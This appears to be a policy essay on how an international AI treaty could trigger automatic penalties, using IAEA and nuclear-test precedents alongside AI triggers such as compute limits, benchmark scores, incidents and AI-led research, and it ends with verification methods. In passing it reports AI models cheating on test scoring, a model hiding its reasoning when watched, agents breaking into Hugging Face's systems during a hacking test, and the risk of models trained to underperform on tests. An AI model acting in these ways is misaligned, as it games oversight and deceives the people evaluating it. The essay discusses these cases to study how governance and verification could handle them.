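In the first case, most of the delay came before the finding. The director general reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and breached its obligations. But the British, French and German foreign ministers had visited Tehran three weeks earlier, and Iran had agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections. In return, the three governments would not seek to send the case to the Security Council that November.

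The finding came nearly two years later, after Iran had restarted part of its programme. The vote was 22 to one with 12 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Even then, the resolution left the "timing and content" of the required report to be decided later. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, said in an interview published by the IAEA that the timing would depend largely on the negotiations.

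The Board used the same phrase twenty years later. It found Iran in non-compliance in paragraph 3 of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and postponed the report in paragraph 6. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. In another resolution in June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing in twelve months to remedy its non-compliance, but it again postponed the report. The Board voted to send it that September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. This was 454 days after the finding, long enough for the company in the earlier example to complete seven training runs at the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

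Some of the delay was useful. Iran kept most of its enrichment work suspended between 2003 and 2005, which it might not have done if the Board had reported it at once. The second delay is harder to judge because of the war, but by the time the Board voted, hardly anyone expected much from the report. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the vote "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

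The duty to report has also made the Board reluctant to find non-compliance. In February 1993 the evidence against North Korea was overwhelming, but the Board left the word "non-compliance" out of its resolution because using it would have obliged the Board to tell the Security Council. It made the finding that April, after North Korea had announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

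In 2004 the IAEA reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the other material used in bombs. The Board called this a "serious concern" but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Goldschmidt, who considers it a clear case of non-compliance, says the Board held back because South Korea had reported the experiments itself, the quantities were small, and referring the country to the Security Council would have been embarrassing while it was taking part in talks about North Korea's weapons. The Board treated Egypt's undeclared experiments similarly in 2005.

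A report does not have to lead to punishment. After Libya gave up a secret weapons programme, the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in March 2004 "for information purposes only". The Council's president welcomed Libya's cooperation. But governments expected a report on Iran or South Korea to be damaging, so they withheld or delayed the finding of non-compliance.

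### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt (2007) wanted to make the next step automatic too. In *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime*, he argued that a state considering a secret weapons programme should know that the consequences of discovery would be "unavoidable (and not simply possible)". He proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, naming no country, which would take effect whenever the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance.

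The reported state would have to suspend uranium enrichment and similar work for a fixed period, though it could keep its nuclear power stations running. If the IAEA asked for wider inspection powers, such as quick access to people, documents and more locations, the Council would "automatically adopt" a resolution granting them. Other countries could supply the state with nuclear material only if that material would stay under inspection even if the state left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A companion resolution would treat withdrawing from the treaty after a finding of non-compliance as a threat to international peace, and would require the removal of nuclear material and equipment the state had acquired as a member.

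These measures are deliberately mild by the standards of Article 16. Goldschmidt believes the Board would probably have reported Iran in 2003 if his resolution had existed, because governments would have known the main result would be a compulsory suspension of enrichment, not sanctions. The Europeans would then not have needed to delay the report in exchange for a voluntary suspension. This is plausible, though Iran might have refused a compulsory suspension, as it did when the Council demanded one in 2006.

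Goldschmidt's proposal is only partly automatic. He assures the permanent members that they would keep their veto over any resolution about a particular state. But the wider inspection powers require such a resolution, so Russia or China could block them. Only the measures written into the standing resolution itself would not be subject to that veto.

The trigger leaves another gap. In the 2007 version it is the IAEA's report, which the Board can postpone, so the resolution would have had no effect on Iran for the 454 days after June 2025. Goldschmidt's 2009 version starts from the Board's finding instead, but applies the suspension only if the state fails to cooperate "fully and proactively", which governments could dispute for months. He also wanted the Board to treat any special report on a country by the director general as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. He thought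 officials were unlikely to tone down their reports as a result, since a cover-up would ruin the agency's credibility if discovered. That seems a little optimistic, given how carefully the Board has avoided the word "non-compliance".

Christopher Ford, a former US official who attended the Board's meetings on Iran in 2003, liked the idea but worried about giving the Board so much power. Ford (2009) pointed out in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* that under Goldschmidt's plan, the Board would decide which states faced binding measures, and the Security Council could only step in to stop them. The Board's June 2025 finding against Iran passed with 19 of 35 votes, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Ford had seen the Board become bitterly political when its only power was to send a report, and he expected higher stakes to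 make this worse. He also saw no reason why Russia and China would give up their control over individual cases.

Ford was more sceptical of a harsher plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former official. If a state ignored an IAEA finding, the Council would issue a demand in the first week. All trade would stop in the third week, air travel in the fifth and shipping in the seventh, and military action would begin in the ninth. Ford pointed out that a state could escape punishment by fixing the specific violation. Iran had often let inspectors into secret sites once they had discovered them, sometimes after cleaning the sites up, but this did not show that it had stopped looking for a way to build a bomb. An AI treaty could have the same problem if a company deleted an illegal model but kept what it had learned from training it.

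Ford concluded that only modest measures, such as stronger inspection powers, had a chance. The Council has not adopted even those.

### American sanctions after a nuclear test

The United States has gone further in its own law. Under the Glenn amendment of 1994, the president must impose economic and military sanctions on any country that explodes a nuclear device, except the five recognised nuclear powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* describes how the law was applied in South Asia. India carried out tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton announced sanctions on the 13th. Although Pakistan had just seen India sanctioned, it tested on 28 May, and the United States imposed the same sanctions on it.

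The law worked as its drafters intended, imposing a penalty within days of the breach and without a debate in Congress, but it did not stop the tests. It may have helped earlier, since India had prepared a test in 1995 and called it off under American pressure, which included a warning about sanctions. By 1998 a new Indian government had decided that the bomb was worth the sanctions. In terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of punishment was close to 100 per cent, but the penalty was smaller than the gain.

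The sanctions soon became a problem for Americans. Pakistan bought large amounts of American wheat with the help of US government credit guarantees, which the law cut off. *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (Medalia and Rennack, 1998) reports that by 14 July Congress had exempted food exports for a year. In October Congress gave the president power to waive most of the other sanctions for a year.

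Clinton used that power in November. The White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) presented this as a response to "positive steps" by both countries. The waiver therefore let the administration bargain again by offering relief in exchange for restraint, which the fixed penalty had prevented. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries.

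An older American law, the Pressler amendment of 1985, worked less directly. It banned most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this through 1989, despite growing evidence of a bomb programme. For most of that time, Pakistan was helping the United States arm Afghan fighters against Soviet troops. The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush did not certify, which cut off the aid (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). A president could interpret intelligence about a hidden programme, but Clinton could not have denied India's tests, because India had announced them.

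### How governments got the choice back

In each of these cases, governments that disliked an automatic penalty found another point at which to make a decision. The League's members chose which goods to stop selling to Italy, the IAEA's Board put off its findings and reports, Congress changed the law, and the Soviet Union decided at the outset not to join. Making one step of a clause automatic puts more pressure on the steps around it, and the pressure grows with the penalty. Officials can make a finding on fairly strong evidence if it leads only to a closer inspection, but they will look for reasons not to make it if it leads to a blockade.

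The case for automatic punishment is weaker than the case for automatic inspection or a temporary pause. Other states lose almost nothing by demanding a 60-day pause, and if the pause proves mistaken, they can let the company resume its run and compensate it. Nobody can undo a military strike on a data centre. Inspections and pauses will not deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from cheating, but they can give its rivals time to decide what else to do.

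The Glenn amendment came closest to working as written, partly because one government both made the rule and carried it out. A treaty on AI would lack that advantage, though it would also be harder to amend for something like a wheat sale, because the other parties would have to agree. The amendment's trigger was also unusually easy to detect, because seismic stations around the world can record an underground nuclear explosion and governments that test usually want others to know. A company that trains a model above a legal limit has strong reason to hide it, and its computers use power and give off heat much as computers doing lawful work do.

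## Which facts about AI could set off a treaty clause

A nuclear test is easier to detect from abroad than anything a company does with an AI model, so an AI treaty would have to use triggers that are harder to establish. The main candidates are the amount of computing a company uses, a model's score on a test, an incident in which an AI system acts outside its limits, and the share of AI research done by AI systems.

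These facts are in rough order of how much judgement a finding would need. Two inspectors who count the same chips should get the same number, but after reading a year of a laboratory's work, they could easily disagree about how much of it the AI had done. Unfortunately, the facts that are easiest to count are not the ones governments worry about most.

### Chips and computing

A chip count is the simplest trigger. Each party declares its data centres, and inspectors compare the serial numbers they find with the declaration. But the count only indicates how much computing a company could do. To work out how much it did, inspectors also need the chips' speed, the share of their capacity in use and the length of the run, and most of those figures come from the company.

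The share of capacity in use is the easiest figure to dispute. The company in the earlier example used 40 per cent and passed the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the 58th day. At 35 per cent, it would have passed the limit on the 67th. The treaty must also specify the type of operation. Many AI chips work about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, so an inspector who assumed the wrong format could get the total wrong by a factor of two.

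The drafters also have to decide which computation counts. Developers first *pretrain* a model by teaching it to predict text from a very large collection. They then use more computation in *post-training*, for example to make the model better at reasoning. A limit on pretraining alone would let them shift computation to post-training.

Negotiators can settle all of these points beforehand, but the limit itself will still be somewhat arbitrary. LawAI, a legal research organisation, acknowledged this in comments to a Californian working group on AI. It compared thresholds to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which nobody can show to be better than 66, but still considered them useful and necessary. This is right for an automatic clause, because an arbitrary number does little harm as long as everyone can tell whether a company has passed it.

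A more serious problem is that a fixed limit loosens as algorithms improve. If researchers found a method that needed a quarter of the operations, the same company could produce the same model on the 15th day of its run. The inspectors' total would be accurate, but nothing would trigger the clause.

The change could also come suddenly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed international slowdown under which companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them. A consortium would then decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Forbidden techniques would accumulate, and a party that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost at once, without buying more chips. Compute limits, such as those in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore need either a way to be adjusted as algorithms improve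 or a second trigger that does not depend on compute.

One alternative is to regulate risk directly. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares rules on how companies allocate their computing with rules based on an assessment of each company's risk. The group thinks well-run risk assessment would be ideal, since companies could advance when they had good evidence of safety. But it considers such a system more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because the assessments are subjective. Rival governments suspect each other of exactly those faults, which is a strong reason to base a treaty's triggers on something that can be counted.

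### Test scores that depend on the test set-up

Tests of what a model can do are closer to what governments want to know, and they produce numbers, so they look suitable for an automatic clause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

In June 2026 METR published three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust. The model would have exceeded a treaty limit of 100 hours on one of the three figures, and a limit of 40 hours on two.

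There is no neutral way to score a model that cheats on a test, so negotiators would first have to decide what the test is for. A model that tricks the scoring software has not done the task, so it seems wrong to credit it with the result. But it has shown that it can get round a computer system that was supposed to constrain it, which a government might find more worrying than an honest success.

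A model's test score also depends on the software around it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model in unfamiliar environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects any company's model to the test. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

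The foundation compares companies using the standard harness, which is sensible because it tests every model the same way. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous capabilities should probably use the higher score, since anyone who wanted to do harm would use the best software available. But the result would then depend on how hard the testers had tried to improve the harness. A company could finish a lawful model and exceed the treaty's limit a month later, without changing the model, because someone else had written a better harness.

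A model might also behave differently during a test. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host, reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

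An automatic penalty would make this worse by giving companies a reason to want low scores. Most developers now compete to do well on public tests, but under a treaty, a company near the limit would gain by training its model to fail the tests the treaty named. Inspectors would have difficulty telling a weak model from one trained to do badly, a problem that doesn't arise with counting chips.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

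On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds, with developers required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each one. *Perplexity*, which companies already calculate while they train a model, would be the main measure, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

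Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case eight days earlier. As Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains, modern AI rests on training a model to predict a very large body of data, and its other abilities mostly draw on that. Perplexity measures how good the predictions are. A model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Testers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that really did come next, and calculate:

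log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower score means better predictions. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 in recent models. If the score uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to about 45 per cent. This improvement seems modest, but Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76. He expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

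A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a compute limit. If researchers find a way to get better predictions from the same computation, the perplexity score improves, so the limit would not loosen the way a compute limit would. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR employee who made this point in a personal capacity, though he was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

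Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. A clause triggered below 0.90 would stop the first company but not the second. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested measuring uncertainty per byte instead, which would remove this difference. Microsoft could publish a comparable score of 0.819 for its own model only because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data.

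Perplexity also misses capability gains made after pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself acknowledged this drawback, since step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, as thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A perplexity limit adopted in 2023 and set slightly beyond GPT-4 could have failed to trigger restrictions on nearly all the progress that OpenAI made in that time.

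Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. No model can perfectly predict what comes next in a text, so the score cannot fall to zero. Pachocki expects progress to slow as models approach this minimum, with each small gain corresponding to a larger jump in intelligence. Measurement errors would therefore matter most for the most powerful models. The philosopher Toby Ord already worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data.

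An inspectorate could reduce some of these problems by testing models on its own secret text. It would have to guard the text closely, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well and could trigger a false alarm. A company that had seen the text could also train its model to predict it badly and stay within the limit.

OpenAI's plan is much less definite about the rest of the clause. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's essay did not specify the monitoring milestone that would let developers continue, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, and the later essay left these points open. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* ("OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI can surpass people") adds that the proposal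 gives governments no specific role and names no consequence for a company that breaks the limit. According to the essay, interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

A treaty could still use part of the idea. If a model reached a stated score, the treaty could automatically require the company to stop and submit it for review, but people would still make the political decision whether to let the company continue. This arrangement would have the same weakness as the tightening clauses that governments have usually avoided, because a party that disliked a rival's model could keep it in review indefinitely.

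### Incidents, and when the clock starts

Establishing even the basic facts of an incident can take a long time, although an incident seems to need less prediction than a test because the harm has already happened. From 11 to 13 July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the likely attackers were agents it had been running in a test of hacking skills. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August.

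It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to OpenAI, and 46 days to get independent accounts of what the agents had done. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. The circumstances were fairly favourable because the victim spoke publicly within days, both companies were in the same country, and OpenAI investigated itself and let outsiders examine what had happened. If the victim had been in China, a treaty body would have needed OpenAI's records to establish who was responsible, and the United States government might have refused to hand them over.

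A reporting deadline has to run from some event, and the choice of event matters. A bill in the US Congress would require companies to report escapes by their AI systems within 72 hours, according to the commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. If a treaty started the 72 hours at the end of the Hugging Face attack, the report would have been due on 16 July, four days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If the 72 hours started when OpenAI linked the attack to its own systems, the report would have been due on 23 July. The second rule is fairer, but a company could delay its deadline by investigating slowly.

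The treaty could avoid this problem with a duty that begins when the victim reports an attack. Every company running agents capable of the attack would have to search its records and answer within a few days. The parties would still need to agree on who receives the answers. The system involved in June 2026 was an Australian government portal, and a government in that position will expect to learn of the access directly and quickly.

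Drafters would also have to decide how serious an incident must be. A rule that covered every escape would need little judgement, but according to the commentary on the American bill, no networked environment is completely secure, so reports could be frequent. Limiting the rule to "serious" incidents would lead to disputes over which ones qualified, much as the IAEA's governors argued over "non-compliance".

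Reported incidents could fall without AI becoming safer. A developer can stop escapes by training a model that does not try to escape, or accidentally train one that tries only when nobody is watching. As the same commentary points out, outsiders would see fewer reports in both cases. A heavy automatic penalty could also reduce reports by leading companies to stop looking for incidents. The legal effect of an incident should therefore be mild enough that companies still want to find out what happened. A duty to preserve the records and show them to investigators would be a reasonable start.

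### How much research AI does, and Amodei's waiting period

Many AI researchers worry most about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. If this happened quickly, a country slightly ahead could gain an overwhelming lead before its rivals could respond. The share of research done by AI is therefore an obvious thing to watch, but the hardest of the four facts to measure.

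Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This is a large increase if the measure is sound, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure depends on what "led" means. OpenAI has also published figures on AI-assisted research, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes as internal measurements.

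An honest company can report very different figures for the share of its work done by AI, depending on whether it counts tasks or hours. Suppose that in one week AI agents complete 80 coding tasks that would each have taken a person an hour, while human researchers complete 20 tasks that take 16 hours each. The AI did 80 per cent of the tasks but only 20 per cent of the work measured in human hours. If the treaty limited AI's share to 50 per cent, the company would have broken the limit counting by tasks but not by hours. Neither figure measures who came up with the important ideas.

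For these reasons, the share is better suited to a reporting duty than to a penalty. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi writes that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has called for companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated. Regular reports would at least show whether the share was rising or falling within each company, provided the company kept the same definition.

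Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that does not require measuring the share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation. Under one of them, a company that developed a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to enhance future frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

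Amodei was writing about a national law, but the idea would suit a treaty fairly well. Its legal effect is a wait of a set number of days, so nobody has to negotiate it after the event. The wait also gives rivals some warning. In the earlier example, the training run took 58 days, so with a 60-day wait the company could not use the new model for research until about four months after the run began.

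The trigger is less clear, because someone has to judge whether a model's capabilities are "significantly" greater, and the company has an interest in answering no. Drafters could remove this judgement by applying the wait to every new model above a compute limit. They would then have to define when training ends, because a developer can keep updating a model in small steps. They would also have to define research. An engineer could presumably ask the new model to fix a fault in the company's payroll software, but asking it to fix one in the company's training software would break the rule. An inspectorate could tell which had happened only by seeing how thousands of employees used the model.

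Critics mostly think the wait is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the model's assumptions are contested. Lifland supports the idea but would like a longer period.

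Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, while the pretraining delay would gain only two or three days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that 14 days was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add 84 days.

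Another part of Amodei's plan would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability levels until safety had improved. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, according to Common Dreams (2026). They fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Amodei also wants the law to require risk reports, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that a company would find difficult to game.

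These objections are stronger against capability limits than against the waiting period. Under a capability limit, a regulator that misjudges a model's danger may let the model through, whereas a fixed wait applies regardless of the regulator's judgment. The main weakness of a fixed wait is that it ends on schedule even if the tests have found something alarming. A treaty would need a separate clause for that case, and the decision to use the clause would be political.

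### Wagman's early warnings

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed triggers for an agreement between the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) responds to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which Amodei (2026) called for slower progress. She argues that the two governments should agree on when to brake rather than negotiate how fast AI may advance, and that they should do so before an AI system can copy itself or evade control, because intervention might then be too late.

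Under this plan, agreed development steps would slow or stop when indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Wagman gives examples of the indicators but not their thresholds. An automatic clause would need much more detail:

| Wagman's indicator | What the treaty would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Rapid growth in the AI research that AI does by itself | A unit for measuring research and a maximum rate of growth |
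| More sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations | Which actions count as manipulation, and who reads the test records |
| Sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities | The tests, the harness and the scores |
| Unusual increases in computing | A normal level for each site and a permitted rise |
| Practices that greatly reduce human visibility into AI systems | A list of banned practices, which companies could work around |

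Only the computing indicator is close to countable, and a company might still have a good explanation for the figure, such as a large new customer. The overall condition is harder to judge because it compares the speed of dangerous progress with the speed of safety work, which have no common unit. The United States and China would probably disagree about it in the cases where it mattered.

Wagman is right that a trigger has to come early to be useful, but early signs also have more possible innocent explanations than later ones.

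### How often an alarm would be right

To see the size of the problem, suppose a treaty covers 200 data centres, and a sensor at each one is checked every month for signs of an illegal training run. Each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks and detects 90 per cent of real breaches, but a real breach happens only once in five years. For simplicity, suppose each breach coincides with just one check.

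The treaty body carries out 2,400 checks a year. Its sensor gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks where there is no breach, which produces about 24 false alarms a year. It detects an average of 0.18 real breaches a year, or 0.9 every five years. Fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are therefore real, because breaches are so rare compared with the number of checks.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree helps enormously. Both will give a false alarm together in only 1 per cent of 1 per cent of checks, but both will detect a real breach only 81 per cent of the time:

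| | One sensor | Two sensors that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in five years | 120 | 1.2 |
| Real breaches detected in five years | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.7 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Chance of missing a breach | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |

Reducing false alarms this way nearly doubles the chance of missing a breach. That might be acceptable for a small violation, but less so if a single secret training run could give a rival a decisive advantage. The parties might then prefer to accept more false alarms and attach a milder consequence to each.

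The 40 per cent figure also depends on the sensors being independent. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that affected both sensors, such as a faulty software update, the treaty body would get about 13 joint false alarms in five years instead of 1.2, and only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be real. An electricity meter and a network traffic monitor would be less likely to raise false alarms together than two meters from the same manufacturer, though a scheduled upgrade at the data centre might still set off both.

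No one can know beforehand how often parties will cheat. If there were one real breach every year instead of one every five years, an alarm from the two sensors would be right about 77 per cent of the time. A government that trusts its rival less will therefore believe the same alarm more readily, and two governments could reach opposite conclusions from identical readings in good faith.

Suppose the treaty suspended work at a site for 60 days after every alarm from a single sensor. The false alarms would stop work for a total of 1,440 days a year across the 200 sites, or about 2 per cent of the total. Governments could probably accept that loss, but they would find two false accusations a month harder to accept. Officials who had seen a hundred false alarms might well ignore a real one.

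A better rule would use the first alarm only to start a second check by a different method, at about 24 of the 200 sites each year. Work would stop only if the second check also found a breach. The chance of missing a breach would still be 19 per cent, and repeating the checks each month would not necessarily reduce it, because a company that has fooled a sensor once can probably do it again.

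## Verification fast enough for an automatic clause

A second check is useful only if both governments believe the result and get it before the cheater has benefited. Ordinary monitoring can be looser. An intelligence agency can gather hints about a rival for years, and its government can decide in private how much they prove. An automatic clause removes that private decision, so the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as proof.

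Drafters of an automatic clause need evidence that every party accepts, including the one it incriminates. They also need to know the verification method's error rate, which limits how heavy a penalty they can attach to its findings. The result must arrive within the *response window*, the time a state has to act on a rival's breach before the breach gives the rival a decisive advantage.

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched medium-range missiles, they measured neutrons to tell similar missiles apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts on any side can check such a measurement, but researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence of danger that the whole field would accept.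 A limit on computing avoids much of this problem because both sides can measure chips and electricity.

### The test ban's sensors

The nuclear test ban treaty has the best existing system for giving every party the same evidence at once. Of the 321 stations planned for its International Monitoring System, 170 detect vibrations in the ground, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive material. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, where software matches signals from different stations and produces a first list of events within about two hours. Analysts then correct the list. Signatories can receive the raw data as well as the lists, so no government has to rely on a rival's sensors or the Vienna staff's opinion.

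The system's staff can screen out events that look natural, such as very deep earthquakes, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to the states.

North Korea's tests show the difference between detecting an explosion and establishing that it was nuclear. On 12 February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded an explosion, and governments had an estimate of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. But the vibrations alone could not prove that the explosion was nuclear, since a huge quantity of ordinary explosives would shake the ground in much the same way. That proof comes from radioactive gases such as xenon, which can leak from a test site. Fifty-five days after the 2013 test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon consistent with it, but the monitoring network found none after the test of May 2009.

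An automatic penalty triggered by xenon would therefore have started eight weeks after the 2013 test and would not have started at all after the 2009 test. A penalty triggered by vibrations could have started the same day, but a state that had set off only ordinary explosives could fairly have objected. Governments avoided this problem because North Korea announced its tests. In 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the first test, before the network had found any xenon.

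A secret test would be much harder to deal with. In May 2010, stations in East Asia detected xenon and other products of nuclear fission. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish physicist, later argued that North Korea had carried out a very small, unannounced test. Other scientists, who had largely the same data, searched the seismic records and disputed this.

An AI treaty could send meter readings from declared data centres to every party at the same time. To make findings automatic, it would also need a formula for determining from those readings whether a party had complied. The parties would have to accept the formula before they knew who would be found in violation.

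### Methods that could feed a clause

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were less sure about a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, rating it "maybe". They assumed difficult conditions, such as training spread over many small sites, so a narrower rule might be verifiable sooner.

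The simplest tool is a register in which owners declare their chips and where they keep them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set one up in under a year. Their estimate assumes political will like that in the United States after the September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. A register can directly trigger an automatic clause in one case, when a declaration misses its deadline, because nobody needs to interpret a missing declaration.

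Checking that the declarations are complete is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Using these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is twice as many as the company in the earlier example used.

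New chips are easier to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Once installed, a chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take two to four years to introduce. The method's weak point is the secret key each chip uses to identify itself, because anyone who extracts the key can make a device elsewhere answer in the chip's place.

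Satellites can help find large undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips about as fast as those in the earlier example, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. They think nobody can rule out the existence of even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner takes trouble to hide it. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

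How much this matters depends on the limit. A hidden site with 10,000 such chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and someone would probably reveal it before then. But if better algorithms forced the parties to lower the limit to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same site would reach it in about three months. The treaty would then depend on finding sites near the edge of what satellites can detect.

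Inspectors can count chips at declared sites as soon as a government lets them in. Posting inspectors there permanently would remove the delay of arranging access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power station since 1978, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

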